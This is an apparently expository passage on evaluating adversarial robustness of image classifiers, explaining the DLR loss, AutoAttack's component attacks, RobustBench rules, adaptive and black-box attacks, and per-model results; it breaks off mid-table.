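The DLR loss, short for difference of logits ratio, addresses the problem of large logits described earlier. The gradient of the cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the gradients of the logits z:

∇CE = (p_y − 1) · ∇z_y + Σ over i ≠ y of p_i · ∇z_i

where p_i is the probability that the classifier gives to class i, and y is the correct class. If p_y is close to 1, all the weights are close to 0. Small weights do no harm in themselves, because they leave the sign of the gradient intact until the computer rounds them to exactly zero.

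Suppose a classifier with three classes outputs logits 6, 4 and 1, with 6 for the correct class. Multiplying all three by the same positive number doesn't change the predicted class, but it does change the cross-entropy gradient that the attacker uses.

| Logits | p_y | Probability of the second class | DLR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6, 4, 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 | −0.4 |
| 60, 40, 10 | rounds to 1 | about 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −0.4 |
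| 600, 400, 100 | rounds to 1 | about 10⁻⁸⁷, rounds to 0 | −0.4 |

In the second row, the weight of the correct class is zero in the single precision that most networks use. The gradient still raises the second class's score but no longer lowers the correct class's score. In the third row, every weight is zero, so APGD with cross-entropy cannot move.

DLR divides the margin by another difference between logits:

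DLR = −(z_y − max over i ≠ y of z_i) / (z_π1 − z_π3)

where z_π1 is the highest logit and z_π3 the third highest. For the logits 6, 4 and 1, this gives −(6 − 4)/(6 − 1) = −0.4. For 600, 400 and 100, it gives −200/500, which is again −0.4. Since the loss has the same value at every point of the image space, its gradient is the same too. Adding a constant to all logits makes no difference either, because the constant cancels in both differences.

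For an image that the classifier labels correctly, DLR lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only once a wrong class has the highest score. The attack can raise DLR by closing the gap, or margin, between the top two classes. However, a higher DLR does not always mean a smaller margin, because DLR also depends on the third-highest logit. Logits of 6, 5 and 1 give a DLR of −0.2 with a margin of 1, while logits of 6, 4 and −4 give the same DLR with a margin of 2.

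The plain margin loss also avoids the vanishing weights of the cross-entropy, but it still scales with the logits, so a defense could in principle exploit this by making them extremely large or small. Croce and Hein found that robust accuracy on the same model was up to 21 points higher with the margin loss than with DLR, and never more than five points lower. Neither loss helps if the network's gradients are useless, for example because a staircase function is applied to its input.

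### Aiming at one wrong class at a time

AutoAttack uses a targeted form of DLR, which raises the score of one chosen class t:

targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_π1 − (z_π3 + z_π4)/2)

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With logits 6, 4, 1 and 0 and the third class as the target, the old denominator would give a loss of −(6 − 1)/(6 − 1) = −1. The loss would be −1 for any logits with the same ranking, so the gradient would be zero. The new denominator gives −5/5.5, or about −0.91, and the loss responds to changes in the logits. The new formula uses the fourth-highest logit, so APGD-T works only on classifiers with at least four classes.

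The nine targets are the wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered image. CIFAR-10 has only nine wrong classes, so the attack targets all of them, whereas ImageNet has 999. Separate runs help because an untargeted attack may move early toward a class that it cannot reach within ε. On 35 of 36 models for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted attack gave a lower robust accuracy than the untargeted one with five restarts. On one model, the targeted attack gave 35.93% and the untargeted one 48.41%. Part of the gain may come from extra computation, since the targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five. The untargeted attack did better on most MNIST models, but Croce and Hein kept the targeted one because Square Attack was stronger than either on that dataset.

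Croce and Hein switched AutoAttack to the targeted versions of APGD-DLR and FAB in August 2020. AutoAttack results reported before then may therefore come from a different set of attacks.

Croce and Hein kept APGD-CE untargeted because researchers already used the cross-entropy loss widely and because the attack did best on classifiers with random components. Raising the cross-entropy keeps lowering the confidence in the correct class even after the predicted label has changed, so the adversarial example is more likely to stay misclassified when the classifier's noise changes.

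### What FAB-T minimises

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, approaches the problem from the other side. APGD fixes the permitted size of the perturbation and looks for the highest loss within it. FAB-T fixes the goal, a particular wrong class t, and looks for the smallest perturbation that gets there:

minimise ‖δ‖∞ subject to z_t(x + δ) ≥ z_y(x + δ), with every pixel value of x + δ between 0 and 1.

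‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any pixel value. To find a small δ, FAB-T treats the boundary between the two classes as flat. Suppose the correct class leads the target by 2, and the absolute values of this lead's slopes with respect to all pixel values add up to 100. If every pixel value moves by 0.02 in the direction that reduces the lead, the lead shrinks by 100 × 0.02 = 2 and the two classes tie. The estimated smallest perturbation is therefore 0.02, or about 5/255, which is within the usual bound of 8/255. If the slopes added up to only 50, the estimate would be 0.04, or about 10/255, and an image at that distance would not count as broken.

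The real boundary is curved, so FAB-T has to repeat the calculation from each new point. The scale of the logits does not affect FAB-T either, because multiplying them by 100 multiplies both the lead and the slopes by 100. But FAB-T depends on the gradients of the logits, so a staircase that sets the slopes to zero defeats it as well.

Untargeted FAB uses the boundaries with all the wrong classes at every step, so it has to compute the gradient of every logit. This is feasible with ten classes but takes far too much computation with ImageNet's thousand. FAB-T uses one boundary at a time, so with the number of targets fixed at nine, the amount of computation doesn't depend on the number of classes.

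### The budget and the size of the squares

If every attack fails on an image, AutoAttack uses 1,900 gradient steps on it (100 for APGD-CE and 900 each for APGD-T and FAB-T) and 5,000 Square Attack queries. If half of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images withstand the gradient attacks, Square Attack may need up to 25 million queries. The computation per step varies between attacks. An APGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, which makes APGD the fastest of the attacks according to Croce and Hein, while a Square Attack query needs only a forward pass.

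AutoAttack stops before the last two halvings in Andriushchenko and colleagues' schedule of square sizes. On a 32×32 image, the squares in the published schedule therefore stop shrinking at 4 pixels per side instead of 2. With the additional early halving in Torchattacks, they would stop at 3. Square Attack in AutoAttack therefore uses all its queries on fairly coarse changes. Raising the limit to 10,000 queries gives the search more time and lets it reach the smaller squares.

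### The worst case and the printed figures

AutoAttack combines the four results image by image, as in the earlier table of attacks A and B. In *Less is more*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues consider the individual contributions of AutoAttack's components insufficiently explored. Croce and Hein's 2020 results give some idea of how much the combination adds to the best single attack. On 19 of the 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers they tested at 8/255, robust accuracy under the combination was at most 0.3 points lower than under the best single attack. On the other six, it was 0.43 to 2.17 points lower.

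By default, the code removes the images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack, then runs APGD-CE on the rest. Each of the three later attacks receives only the images that no earlier attack has broken. This saves time but makes the printed results easy to misread. The user can choose to run every attack on every image instead.

Suppose a classifier labels 850 of 1,000 images correctly. APGD-CE breaks 370 of them and leaves 480. APGD-T breaks 30 of those 480, FAB-T one of the remaining 450, and Square Attack two of the remaining 449. The program then prints these robust accuracies:

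- after APGD-CE: 48.0%
- after APGD-T: 45.0%
- after FAB-T: 44.9%
- after Square Attack: 44.7%

The last figure is the combined result of all four attacks. Square Attack alone, starting from all 850 images, might have left 53%. The gap is about that large on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 classifier, which has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack and 53.10% under Square Attack alone. The program also prints how many images in each batch an attack has broken. In the example, Square Attack broke two of 449 images, but that is not its general success rate, because all 449 had already withstood three gradient attacks.

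To compare the attacks, a researcher has to use the individual mode, which runs each attack separately on all the images that the classifier labels correctly. The worst case over these runs should match the sequential result, apart from small random differences that arise because the attacks pick new random seeds unless the user fixes one.

After each attack, the code reruns the classifier on the images the attack returned and checks the labels. At the end, it prints the size of the largest perturbation. This would show an error like the one Zhang and colleagues had to correct, where perturbations exceeded the permitted size.

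### The standard, plus and rand versions

A figure under the name AutoAttack nearly always means the standard version, but the package contains two others. The plus version is more thorough and runs six attacks:

1. APGD-CE with five restarts
2. untargeted APGD-DLR with five restarts
3. untargeted FAB with five restarts
4. Square Attack with 5,000 queries
5. APGD-T with nine targets
6. FAB-T with nine targets

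The plus version takes up to 3,300 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,900 in the standard version. It runs Square Attack fourth, before the two targeted attacks, so the robust accuracy printed after Square Attack doesn't account for them. The final result is the figure printed after FAB-T.

The rand version, for classifiers that use randomness, runs only APGD-CE and untargeted APGD-DLR. At every step, it averages the gradient over 20 runs of the model to cancel some of the noise, a technique called expectation over transformation. FAB is unsuitable because it stops on or just beyond the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in the noise can restore the correct label.

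The rand version also omits Square Attack, so it includes no black-box attack. In their own experiments on randomised defenses, Croce and Hein used a modified Square Attack that accepted a new square only if it lowered the average loss over 20 runs of the model. They limited it to 1,000 iterations to save time. Their published figures for these defenses therefore come from a different set of attacks than the rand version uses.

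The standard version of AutoAttack can overestimate or underestimate the robust accuracy of a randomized classifier. The noise may mislead the attacks, which makes the measured accuracy too high. But the code checks each attacked image with a single run of the model, so one unlucky draw of the noise is enough to count an image as broken, which makes the measured accuracy too low. Croce and Hein instead classified the same attacked images five times and averaged the results.

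### The warnings

In September 2021, Croce and Hein added automatic checks for cases in which the standard version may be unsuitable or insufficient. Before the first attack, the program runs four checks, three of them on the first batch of images:

- whether the classifier's output is random (the rand version skips this check)
- whether the output consists of logits, as AutoAttack requires
- whether the classifier does extra computation at test time, such as optimising something anew for each image
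- whether there are enough classes for the losses and the number of targets

The check for logits matters because DLR's protection against scaling can fail if the classifier returns probabilities. Logits of 600, 400 and 100 turn into probabilities that the computer rounds to 1, 0 and 0. DLR is then −(1 − 0)/(1 − 0) = −1 for all nearby inputs, so its gradient is zero, which is the problem DLR was meant to solve.

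After the last attack, AutoAttack uses the robust accuracies it recorded along the way to check how much Square Attack lowered the figure. In the standard version, Square Attack can only break images on which three attacks with full access to the model have failed. If it breaks a few, the reason may simply be the limited number of steps in those earlier attacks. A larger drop suggests gradient masking. The final figure is then probably still too high, because Square Attack had only 5,000 queries to find adversarial examples that the gradient attacks missed.

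These checks do not change which attacks run. The program still prints a robust accuracy at the end, and if a paper reports only this number, readers will not know about any warnings. A run without warnings is weak evidence that the number is accurate, because a defense that disrupts both gradients and scores can also stop Square Attack, and then there is no late drop in robust accuracy for the program to detect.

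## Three views of how robustness should be evaluated

Researchers agree that one failed attack proves little, but they disagree about which attacks a defense should face before anyone trusts its robust accuracy. Some want to run the same fixed set of attacks on every model. Others want a new attack designed for each defense. Researchers who study black-box attacks want to measure separately how well a model resists attackers who cannot see its weights. These positions overlap in practice. For example, the RobustBench leaderboard relies on a fixed test but also includes results from attacks designed for individual models.

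### The same test for every model

By 2020, attacks had broken so many published defenses that, according to Croce and Hein, nobody could judge a new one without an independent test. Guidelines for careful evaluation already existed, but even papers that tried to follow them could report misleading figures. Croce and Hein blamed the lack of a protocol that works without being tuned to each new defense. When authors tune attacks on their own defense, they have little incentive to keep going once the attacks fail. A fixed ensemble such as AutoAttack removes the need for tuning. It also makes results comparable, because a gap between two papers' AutoAttack figures can't come from one team using a weaker attack. Croce and Hein want AutoAttack to become "the minimal test for any new defense", but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

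RobustBench turns this idea into rules. Croce and colleagues fix the bound for each dataset and run AutoAttack themselves, independently of the people who built the model. A new entry needs a public paper and the trained weights, though they may temporarily list a model without its weights and mark the result as unverified. They exclude three kinds of model:

- Models whose gradients are generally zero, for example because they round the input. Gradient attacks fail on these, and Croce and colleagues consider gradient-free attacks a weaker substitute.
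- Models with random components. The same image can receive different labels on different runs, so robust accuracy would need another definition, and averaging the gradients over many runs doesn't always produce a strong attack.
- Models that solve an optimisation problem for each image at test time, because computing gradients through that process is very difficult or very expensive.

Croce and colleagues know of no standard attack that works reliably on the defenses RobustBench excludes. They concede that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard and promise to lift them if a reliable test appears. They would also replace AutoAttack if another standardised attack consistently beat it with similar computation. AutoAttack's good record on RobustBench therefore comes from models chosen partly because AutoAttack is suited to evaluating them.

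In early April 2026, RobustBench listed 99 CIFAR-10 models for the l-infinity bound of 8/255. It ranks them by the lowest robust accuracy that any known attack has produced, which may be lower than AutoAttack's figure. The table shows the top five models and the seventh. Most are wide residual networks, a type of convolutional network, and the numbers in their names give depth and width.

| Rank | Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | Lowest known |
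| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| 2 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 3 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |
| 4 | RaWideResNet-70-16 | 93.27% | 71.07% | 71.07% |
| 5 | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 70.69% |
| 7 | RaWideResNet-70-16 with MeanSparse | 93.24% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

MeanSparse is added to a network after adversarial training to reduce how much its internal features vary around their mean. Under AutoAttack, it seems to raise robust accuracy by 1.57 points on the top network and by 1.01 points on the RaWideResNet. The lower figures come from APGD combined with BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). This attack runs the real network forward, but computes gradients with a smooth approximation in place of any layer that lacks useful ones. For a step function that rounds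 pixel values, the approximation can pass its input through unchanged, which gives PGD a nonzero gradient to follow.

With BPDA, both MeanSparse models have lower robust accuracy than the same networks without MeanSparse. The same happens on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-70-16 that RobustBench ranks first at 42.66%. With MeanSparse, that network reaches 44.78% under AutoAttack but only 42.25% under APGD with BPDA. On all three networks, the improvement measured with AutoAttack disappears under an attack adapted to the defense.

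### An attack designed for each defense

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives reason to expect results like these. It argues that researchers have tuned and tested existing attacks only on existing defenses, so those attacks may well fail on a new defense for reasons unrelated to robustness. Because a claim of robustness means that no attack succeeds, the paper says evaluators should assume an attacker who has unlimited patience and knows how the defense works. Assuming that the attacker knows the defense follows Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system's security must not depend on keeping its design secret. Carlini and colleagues consider tests with attacks not adapted to the defense necessary, but of "very limited utility".

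Developers can also tune a defense to a fixed test, changing it until AutoAttack's figure improves, even if the changes only make the attacks less effective without making the model more robust. Croce and colleagues recognise this danger and invite adaptive evaluations partly to counter it.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how to design an adaptive attack. They read a defense's paper and code and guess which component makes existing attacks fail. They then write a loss aimed at that component, choose a method to optimise it, and use the result to revise their guess. A higher loss has to mean a stronger attack, because otherwise even a perfect search for the highest loss may end at an image that the model still labels correctly. Their attacks broke all thirteen defenses they studied and were consistently simpler than the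 attacks in the defenses' own papers. No single strategy would have worked on every defense, and they conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

Nearly all of those defenses had already faced attacks that their authors called adaptive. Some authors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. So requiring adaptive attacks doesn't stop authors from testing their own work too gently. Someone with the skill and motivation to break the defense has to do the testing, and such people are scarce. RobustML, an earlier website, relied on outside researchers to submit evaluations, but Croce and colleagues found that too few did. RobustBench's FAQ describes adaptive evaluations as valuable but very time-consuming and impossible to standardise. Their results are also hard to compare, since a defense that an expert attacked for a month will tend to look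 worse than one attacked for an afternoon.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend at least one gradient-free attack. If it beats the white-box attacks, on average or on more than a few individual images, they treat that as strong evidence of gradient masking. AutoAttack uses a version of this check, issuing a warning when Square Attack, which runs last, lowers robust accuracy further. Croce and colleagues set the threshold at 0.2 percentage points, or 20 images out of 10,000, and flag any leaderboard model that exceeds it as possibly needing an adaptive attack.

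Tramèr and colleagues also use black-box methods for the attack itself. Even with full access to the weights, they sometimes found that a score-based or decision-based search worked better than a gradient-based attack when the loss surface was jagged.

### Black-box attackers as a separate measurement

Companies that offer image classifiers over the internet usually keep the weights private, so attackers have to rely on querying the model or using substitute models. Djilani and colleagues argue that black-box attacks are therefore important for assessing systems in use, and that researchers have tested them badly. White-box research has a standard attack and a leaderboard of strong models, while papers on black-box attacks still tend to use large perturbations and small, undefended networks. An attack's success under those conditions may be a poor measure of the risk to a well-defended model.

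The largest standardized comparison of such attacks is *BlackboxBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2023), which covers 29 query-based and 30 transfer-based attacks in 14,950 evaluations. It includes both ordinary and adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Djilani and colleagues wanted to add the newer robust models from RobustBench, both as targets and as surrogates. A robust surrogate can help an attacker because perturbations built on it may transfer better to other robust models. Djilani and colleagues found that none of the developers of the top 20 defenses on RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard had examined this risk.

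*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) calls for evidence of robustness against both white-box and black-box attackers, because gradient masking can make a model survive a particular white-box attack without being robust. Carlini and colleagues write that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness, but not the reverse. This is true of actual robustness, which surviving one white-box attack doesn't establish.

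A white-box test also doesn't measure how hard the remaining adversarial examples are to find. Suppose AutoAttack gives classifiers A and B the same upper bound on robust accuracy, 50%. An attacker limited to 1,000 queries might leave A classifying 75% of images correctly and B only 58%. A company that hides its weights and limits queries would then have good reason to choose A.

The value of that advantage depends on whether the weights stay secret. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defense if the defender can easily replace it and an attacker can't extract it through queries. Weights meet neither condition well, because replacing them means training another model, and an attacker can use the model's answers to train a surrogate that behaves similarly. *Beware the Black-Box* concentrates on attackers who have training data and, in the stronger case, can also query the model. It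 leaves out attacks that rely on queries alone, in part because a form of gradient masking can stop the ones that need the model's scores. Square Attack is one of these score-based attacks, so even researchers who want black-box tests may not choose it as their main one.

Black-box tests are also a poor substitute for white-box tests for estimating robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues point to a leaderboard built on RayS, a strong decision-based attack. The leaderboard tended to overestimate robust accuracy, even compared with the figures in the defenses' own papers.

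### Whether the standard setting is representative

In *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?*, Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2021) object to the setting RobustBench uses to test its CIFAR-10 models. They argue that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so strongly that a simple detector would catch nearly all of them, and that results on 32×32 images don't carry over to larger ones.

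Their detector splits an image into coarse and fine patterns with a Fourier transform and passes the strength of each pattern to a simple classifier trained to recognise attacked images. They multiply each attack's success rate by the share of attacked images that the detector misses. If an attack always succeeds and the detector misses 43% of its images, 43% of attempts succeed undetected. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 for a detector that takes only the images as input and uses a random forest as its classifier.

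| Attack | Success rate | Success without detection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM (one gradient step) | 95.08% | 0% |
| PGD | 99.27% | 0% |
| AutoAttack | 100% | 0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100% | 42.67% |
| DeepFool | 100% | 53.33% |

Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool are harder to detect, as expected of attacks that look for the smallest perturbation that works. On ImageNet images reduced to 32×32 pixels, 11% of AutoAttack's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with only 4.33% at 64×64. Lorenz and colleagues repeated the test with smaller bounds and still considered AutoAttack's changes too strong.

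The experiment has three weaknesses as a criticism of the leaderboard. Lorenz and colleagues attacked a network trained without any defense, which far smaller perturbations would have fooled, so their results don't show whether RobustBench ranks robust models correctly. The attacks also weren't designed to evade the detector. Carlini and colleagues reject such tests because a real attacker would try to evade it, and Tramèr and colleagues report a technique that gets past many detectors by imitating the internal features of an ordinary image. Finally, the detector caught all of AutoAttack's images on CIFAR-10, but its published score implies about eight false alarms for every 100 attacked images it caught.

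Lorenz and colleagues have a stronger case when they doubt that a CIFAR-10 figure predicts safety in practice. Croce and colleagues agree that a good result on RobustBench doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to deploy, and describe robustness to small perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues similarly defend testing against small, well-defined changes, arguing that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too. RobustBench also has a separate leaderboard for ImageNet, whose images are larger.

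*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well-behaved, cites this objection as one reason for using FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack in its main results. But Lorenz and colleagues' detector caught FGSM and PGD just as reliably on CIFAR-10, and larger images made those attacks easier to detect too. The study's better reason is that AutoAttack pushed nearly all models without adversarial training below 10% accuracy, which leaves little to compare. A weaker attack can separate such models, but its figures are looser upper bounds on their robust accuracy.

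### The factual questions behind the disagreement

Some of this dispute is about aims, and no experiment will settle whether a hidden model deserves its own test. The rest depends on five questions that experiments can answer:

- How often does Square Attack break images that have withstood all three gradient attacks? If this happens only on models with masked gradients, its main use in AutoAttack is as a warning.
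- How far do the query budget, the bound and the number of test images move the result? A fixed test gives comparable figures only if everyone uses the same settings.
- What does AutoAttack report for defenses that RobustBench excludes, such as those with random components? Authors of such defenses can still run AutoAttack and publish the number.
- How much lower can other attacks push the figure on models that RobustBench accepts? The three MeanSparse models lost between two and just over three points, while less than one point separates third place from fifth on CIFAR-10.
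- Do the models that rank highest under AutoAttack also hold up best against attackers without the weights? Djilani and colleagues conclude that white-box robustness could serve as a proxy for black-box robustness. If they are right, a company that hides its weights can choose a model from the existing leaderboard.

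## On which models Square Attack finds more than gradient attacks

In 2020, Croce and Hein ran each of AutoAttack's four attacks separately on 49 classifiers, so their results show on which models Square Attack, which uses no gradients, does better than the gradient attacks. The models are old, and the best CIFAR-10 classifier among them had a robust accuracy of 59.53% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.71% for the leader on RobustBench in April 2026. But they include many failed defenses, where the four attacks' results differ most.

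The table gives robust accuracy for eight of the classifiers, named after the people who trained them. The bound is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 (0.031 for Xiao's network, which is almost the same), 0.3 on MNIST and 4/255 on ImageNet.

| Classifier | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
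| CIFAR-10, Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| CIFAR-10, Zhang and Xu | 90.25% | 71.40% | 37.54% | 38.99% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| CIFAR-10, Pang | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10, Chan | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| CIFAR-10, Xiao | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| MNIST, Mądry | 98.53% | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% |
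| ImageNet, Engstrom | 63.4% | 31.0% | 27.7% | 28.4% | 46.8% | 27.6% |

Square Attack leaves the lowest robust accuracy of AutoAttack's four attacks on Xiao's network and on eight of the nine MNIST models, including Mądry's. On the ninth, APGD-T leaves 0.00%, so no attack could do better. On the other 39 of the 49 classifiers, APGD-T matches or beats Square Attack, usually by a wide margin.

### Networks with useful gradients

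Carmon's and Mądry's CIFAR-10 networks are adversarially trained, and an attacker can use their gradients effectively. Square Attack just searches more slowly on such networks. Croce and Hein tested 25 CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255. For 17 of them, robust accuracy was 6 to 14 points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack.

Gradient attacks receive much more information than Square Attack does. The gradient of the loss for a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 slopes, one for each pixel value, so the 100 steps of APGD-CE yield about 307,000. Square Attack's 5,000 queries yield 5,000 margins, and the attack uses each one only to decide whether to keep a square.

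Square Attack's disadvantage grows with image size. Engstrom and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 and another on ImageNet. Square Attack measures robust accuracy 8.9 points higher than AutoAttack does on the first and 19.2 points higher on the second. An ImageNet image of 224×224 pixels has about 150,000 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image, but AutoAttack allows Square Attack the same 5,000 queries for both. The squares also stay large on ImageNet, where the smallest that AutoAttack uses are 25 pixels wide, so the attack never refines smaller details.

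### Networks where only some gradient attacks fail

Square Attack beats APGD-CE on seven of the 31 CIFAR-10 classifiers tested for l-infinity robustness, but APGD-T beats Square Attack on six of those seven.

Pang's network, on which changing the loss lowered the robust accuracy measured with APGD by 89 points, shows how this happens. Its gradients are masked only under the cross-entropy loss. Square Attack uses the margin loss instead, so it avoids the masking and lowers robust accuracy to 35.82%. With a suitable loss, however, APGD also finds adversarial examples for the remaining images.

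Zhang and Xu's network, trained with adversarial interpolation, is harder to explain. Square Attack lowers its accuracy to 66.88%, only 4.5 points below the APGD-CE result, while APGD-T lowers it to 37.54%. The gradients therefore evidently contain useful information, but short steps that increase the cross-entropy don't exploit it. PGD with the extreme step size of 2ε, which Croce and Hein liken to a random search, lowered accuracy to 62.52%, compared with 69.36% for APGD with the same loss and five restarts.

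Square Attack, a random search, doesn't do well here, probably in part because it doesn't target a specific class. Aiming APGD at one class at a time lowers robust accuracy from 49.40% to 37.54% on Zhang and Xu's network, but by only 1.1 points on Carmon's.

### Where Square Attack fails badly

Chan's defense regularises a network through its Jacobian, the matrix of slopes of its outputs with respect to its inputs. Two of the gradient attacks make the network misclassify almost every image, while Square Attack leaves 71.43% correctly classified. Croce and Hein measure this kind of shortfall by comparing the robust accuracy under each attack with that under the best attack on the same model. Among the classifiers in their main results, the largest gap is about 70 percentage points for Square Attack, 89 for APGD-CE, 59 for FAB-T and less than 12 for APGD-T.

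Their appendix contains an even worse case for Square Attack. An ensemble of three small networks by Pang and colleagues, tested at the narrower bound of 0.02, has a clean accuracy of 93.44%. APGD-CE reduces this to 0.18%, while Square Attack reduces it only to 88.55%. Square Attack breaks 489 of the 9,344 images that the ensemble labels correctly, although almost all 9,344 have adversarial examples within that bound.

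Gradient masking can't explain these two results, since gradient attacks work very well on both networks. The perturbations that fool these networks may depend on fine patterns that flat squares at least four pixels wide can't reproduce. This explanation is untested, because nobody reran the attack with smaller squares on these models for the 2020 evaluation. High accuracy against Square Attack is therefore poor evidence of robustness, even for a network without masked gradients.

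### How the choice of attack changes the ranking

Square Attack would still rank models correctly if its robust accuracy figure were always about nine points too high. The table shows the five CIFAR-10 networks with the highest robust accuracy under Square Attack, with their ranks among the 25 networks tested at 8/255.

| Classifier | Square Attack | Rank | AutoAttack | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
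| Chan | 71.43% | 1 | 0.26% | 24 |
| Zhang and Xu | 66.88% | 2 | 36.45% | 17 |
| Wang and Zhang | 66.77% | 3 | 26.93% | 22 |
| Carmon | 66.63% | 4 | 59.53% | 1 |
| Alayrac | 66.37% | 5 | 56.03% | 2 |

Zhang and Xu's network is level with Carmon's under Square Attack alone, but 23 points behind it under AutoAttack. Chan's network would rank as the most robust of all under Square Attack alone, even though almost every image it classifies has an adversarial example.

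The two rankings disagree because of eight networks whose robust accuracy is 22 to 71 points higher under Square Attack than under AutoAttack. These are also the eight whose published robust accuracy AutoAttack lowered by more than 15 points, so the original evaluations had overestimated their robustness too. Without these eight, the rankings are similar: the first five networks are in the same order, and the largest move among the remaining 17 is five places. Square Attack can therefore be used to rank similar adversarially trained networks reasonably well, but it can't be used to separate good defenses from bad ones.

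### The k-winners-take-all network

On Xiao's network, Square Attack is the only component that comes close to the combined result. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng proposed the design in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (2019) with the stated aim of defeating gradient-based attacks. In an ordinary network, whether a ReLU unit passes on its input depends only on that input. A k-winners-take-all layer instead passes on only its k largest outputs and sets the rest to zero.

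Suppose k is 2 and the four units of a layer output 5.0, 3.0, 2.9 and 1.0. The next layer receives 5.0, 3.0, 0 and 0. If a small change to the image raises the third output to 3.1, the next layer receives 5.0, 0, 3.1 and 0. This switch changes which units are kept in each later layer, and the class scores jump as a result.

The gradient exists, but it reflects only the units that are winning at one exact point, so it stops being valid almost as soon as the attacker changes the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* uses the term "shattered gradients" for gradients that are missing or wrong in this way. Xiao, Zhong and Zheng argue that replacing the jumps with a smooth approximation, as BPDA does, would also fail because the approximation errors would build up from layer to layer.

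FAB-T performs worst and doesn't break a single image. APGD does better than one might expect, and its targeted version lowers robust accuracy to 32.34%. Part of its success seems to come from trying many points. Five restarts of APGD-CE lower robust accuracy by 7.6 points, from 39.99% to 32.38%, compared with 0.2 points on Mądry's CIFAR-10 network.

Misleading gradients don't affect Square Attack. Each new square produces a different set of winners, and some of these sets happen to give a smaller margin. Because the network is deterministic, a square that reduces the margin has the same effect at the next query, so the attack can build on it. With 5,000 queries, Square Attack lowers robust accuracy to 20.44%, and a longer run on 500 images lowered it much further. The paper that introduced the defense had reported 52.4%.

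This case also bears on whether masked gradients can protect a model from black-box attacks. According to *Beware the Black-Box*, Xiao, Zhong and Zheng tested white-box attacks and one weak transfer attack, and claimed that their defense also resisted black-box attacks better than ReLU networks did. If true, this would have been the first defense whose gradient masking stopped both white-box and black-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues broke the defense with a white-box attack that took 400 PGD steps and averaged gradients from nearby points. They suspected that a query-based attack would also work but did not try one, and the Square Attack result suggests they were right.

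### Why MNIST is different

On the eight MNIST models where Square Attack is the strongest component of AutoAttack, it gives a robust accuracy 0.6 to 5.6 percentage points lower than the best gradient attack does. The full AutoAttack, which combines all four attacks, lowers robust accuracy by less than 0.2 points more.

For one of these models, a proven lower bound on robust accuracy shows that Square Attack's figure is nearly right. The model was trained to make such proofs possible, and the bound is 93.32%. Square Attack gives 93.97%, AutoAttack 93.96% and APGD-T 94.88%. The true value must lie between 93.32% and 93.96%, so APGD-T's figure is at least 0.9 percentage points too high and Square Attack's is at most 0.65 points too high.

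The wide bound is probably a large part of the reason. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 (black) or 1 (white), and the two stay well apart when each pixel can change by at most 0.3. A network can therefore learn to ignore any value below about 0.3. Its loss then has long flat stretches, like the staircase described earlier, and Square Attack jumps across them by switching a black pixel directly between 0 and 0.3.

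In *On the Robustness of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Alter, Lapid and Sipper (2024) attacked twelve MNIST networks that had no adversarial training, half of them built from learned curves in place of ordinary weights. With a perturbation bound of 32/255 (about 0.125), PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than Square Attack on ten of the twelve and tied on one. On a small convolutional network, robust accuracy was 0.74% under PGD and 27.38% under Square Attack. They ran Square Attack on only 1,000 images and PGD on the full test set, but sampling can't account for a gap of that size.

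Square Attack's advantage in the 2020 results must therefore come from something other than the handwritten digits. Alter and colleagues' networks differed in both training and bound, so their experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

### An MNIST network under the l2 bound

Andriushchenko and colleagues found a much larger advantage when they attacked Mądry's MNIST network under the l2 bound. The network had been adversarially trained only against l-infinity perturbations, and earlier work had found that its gradients are unreliable for PGD under l2. The table gives robust accuracy at three l2 bounds, with 10,000 queries per image for the black-box attacks.

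| Attack | Bound 2.0 | Bound 2.5 | Bound 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD, 1 restart | 79.6% | 69.2% | 57.6% |
| PGD, 10 restarts | 67.4% | 51.3% | 29.8% |
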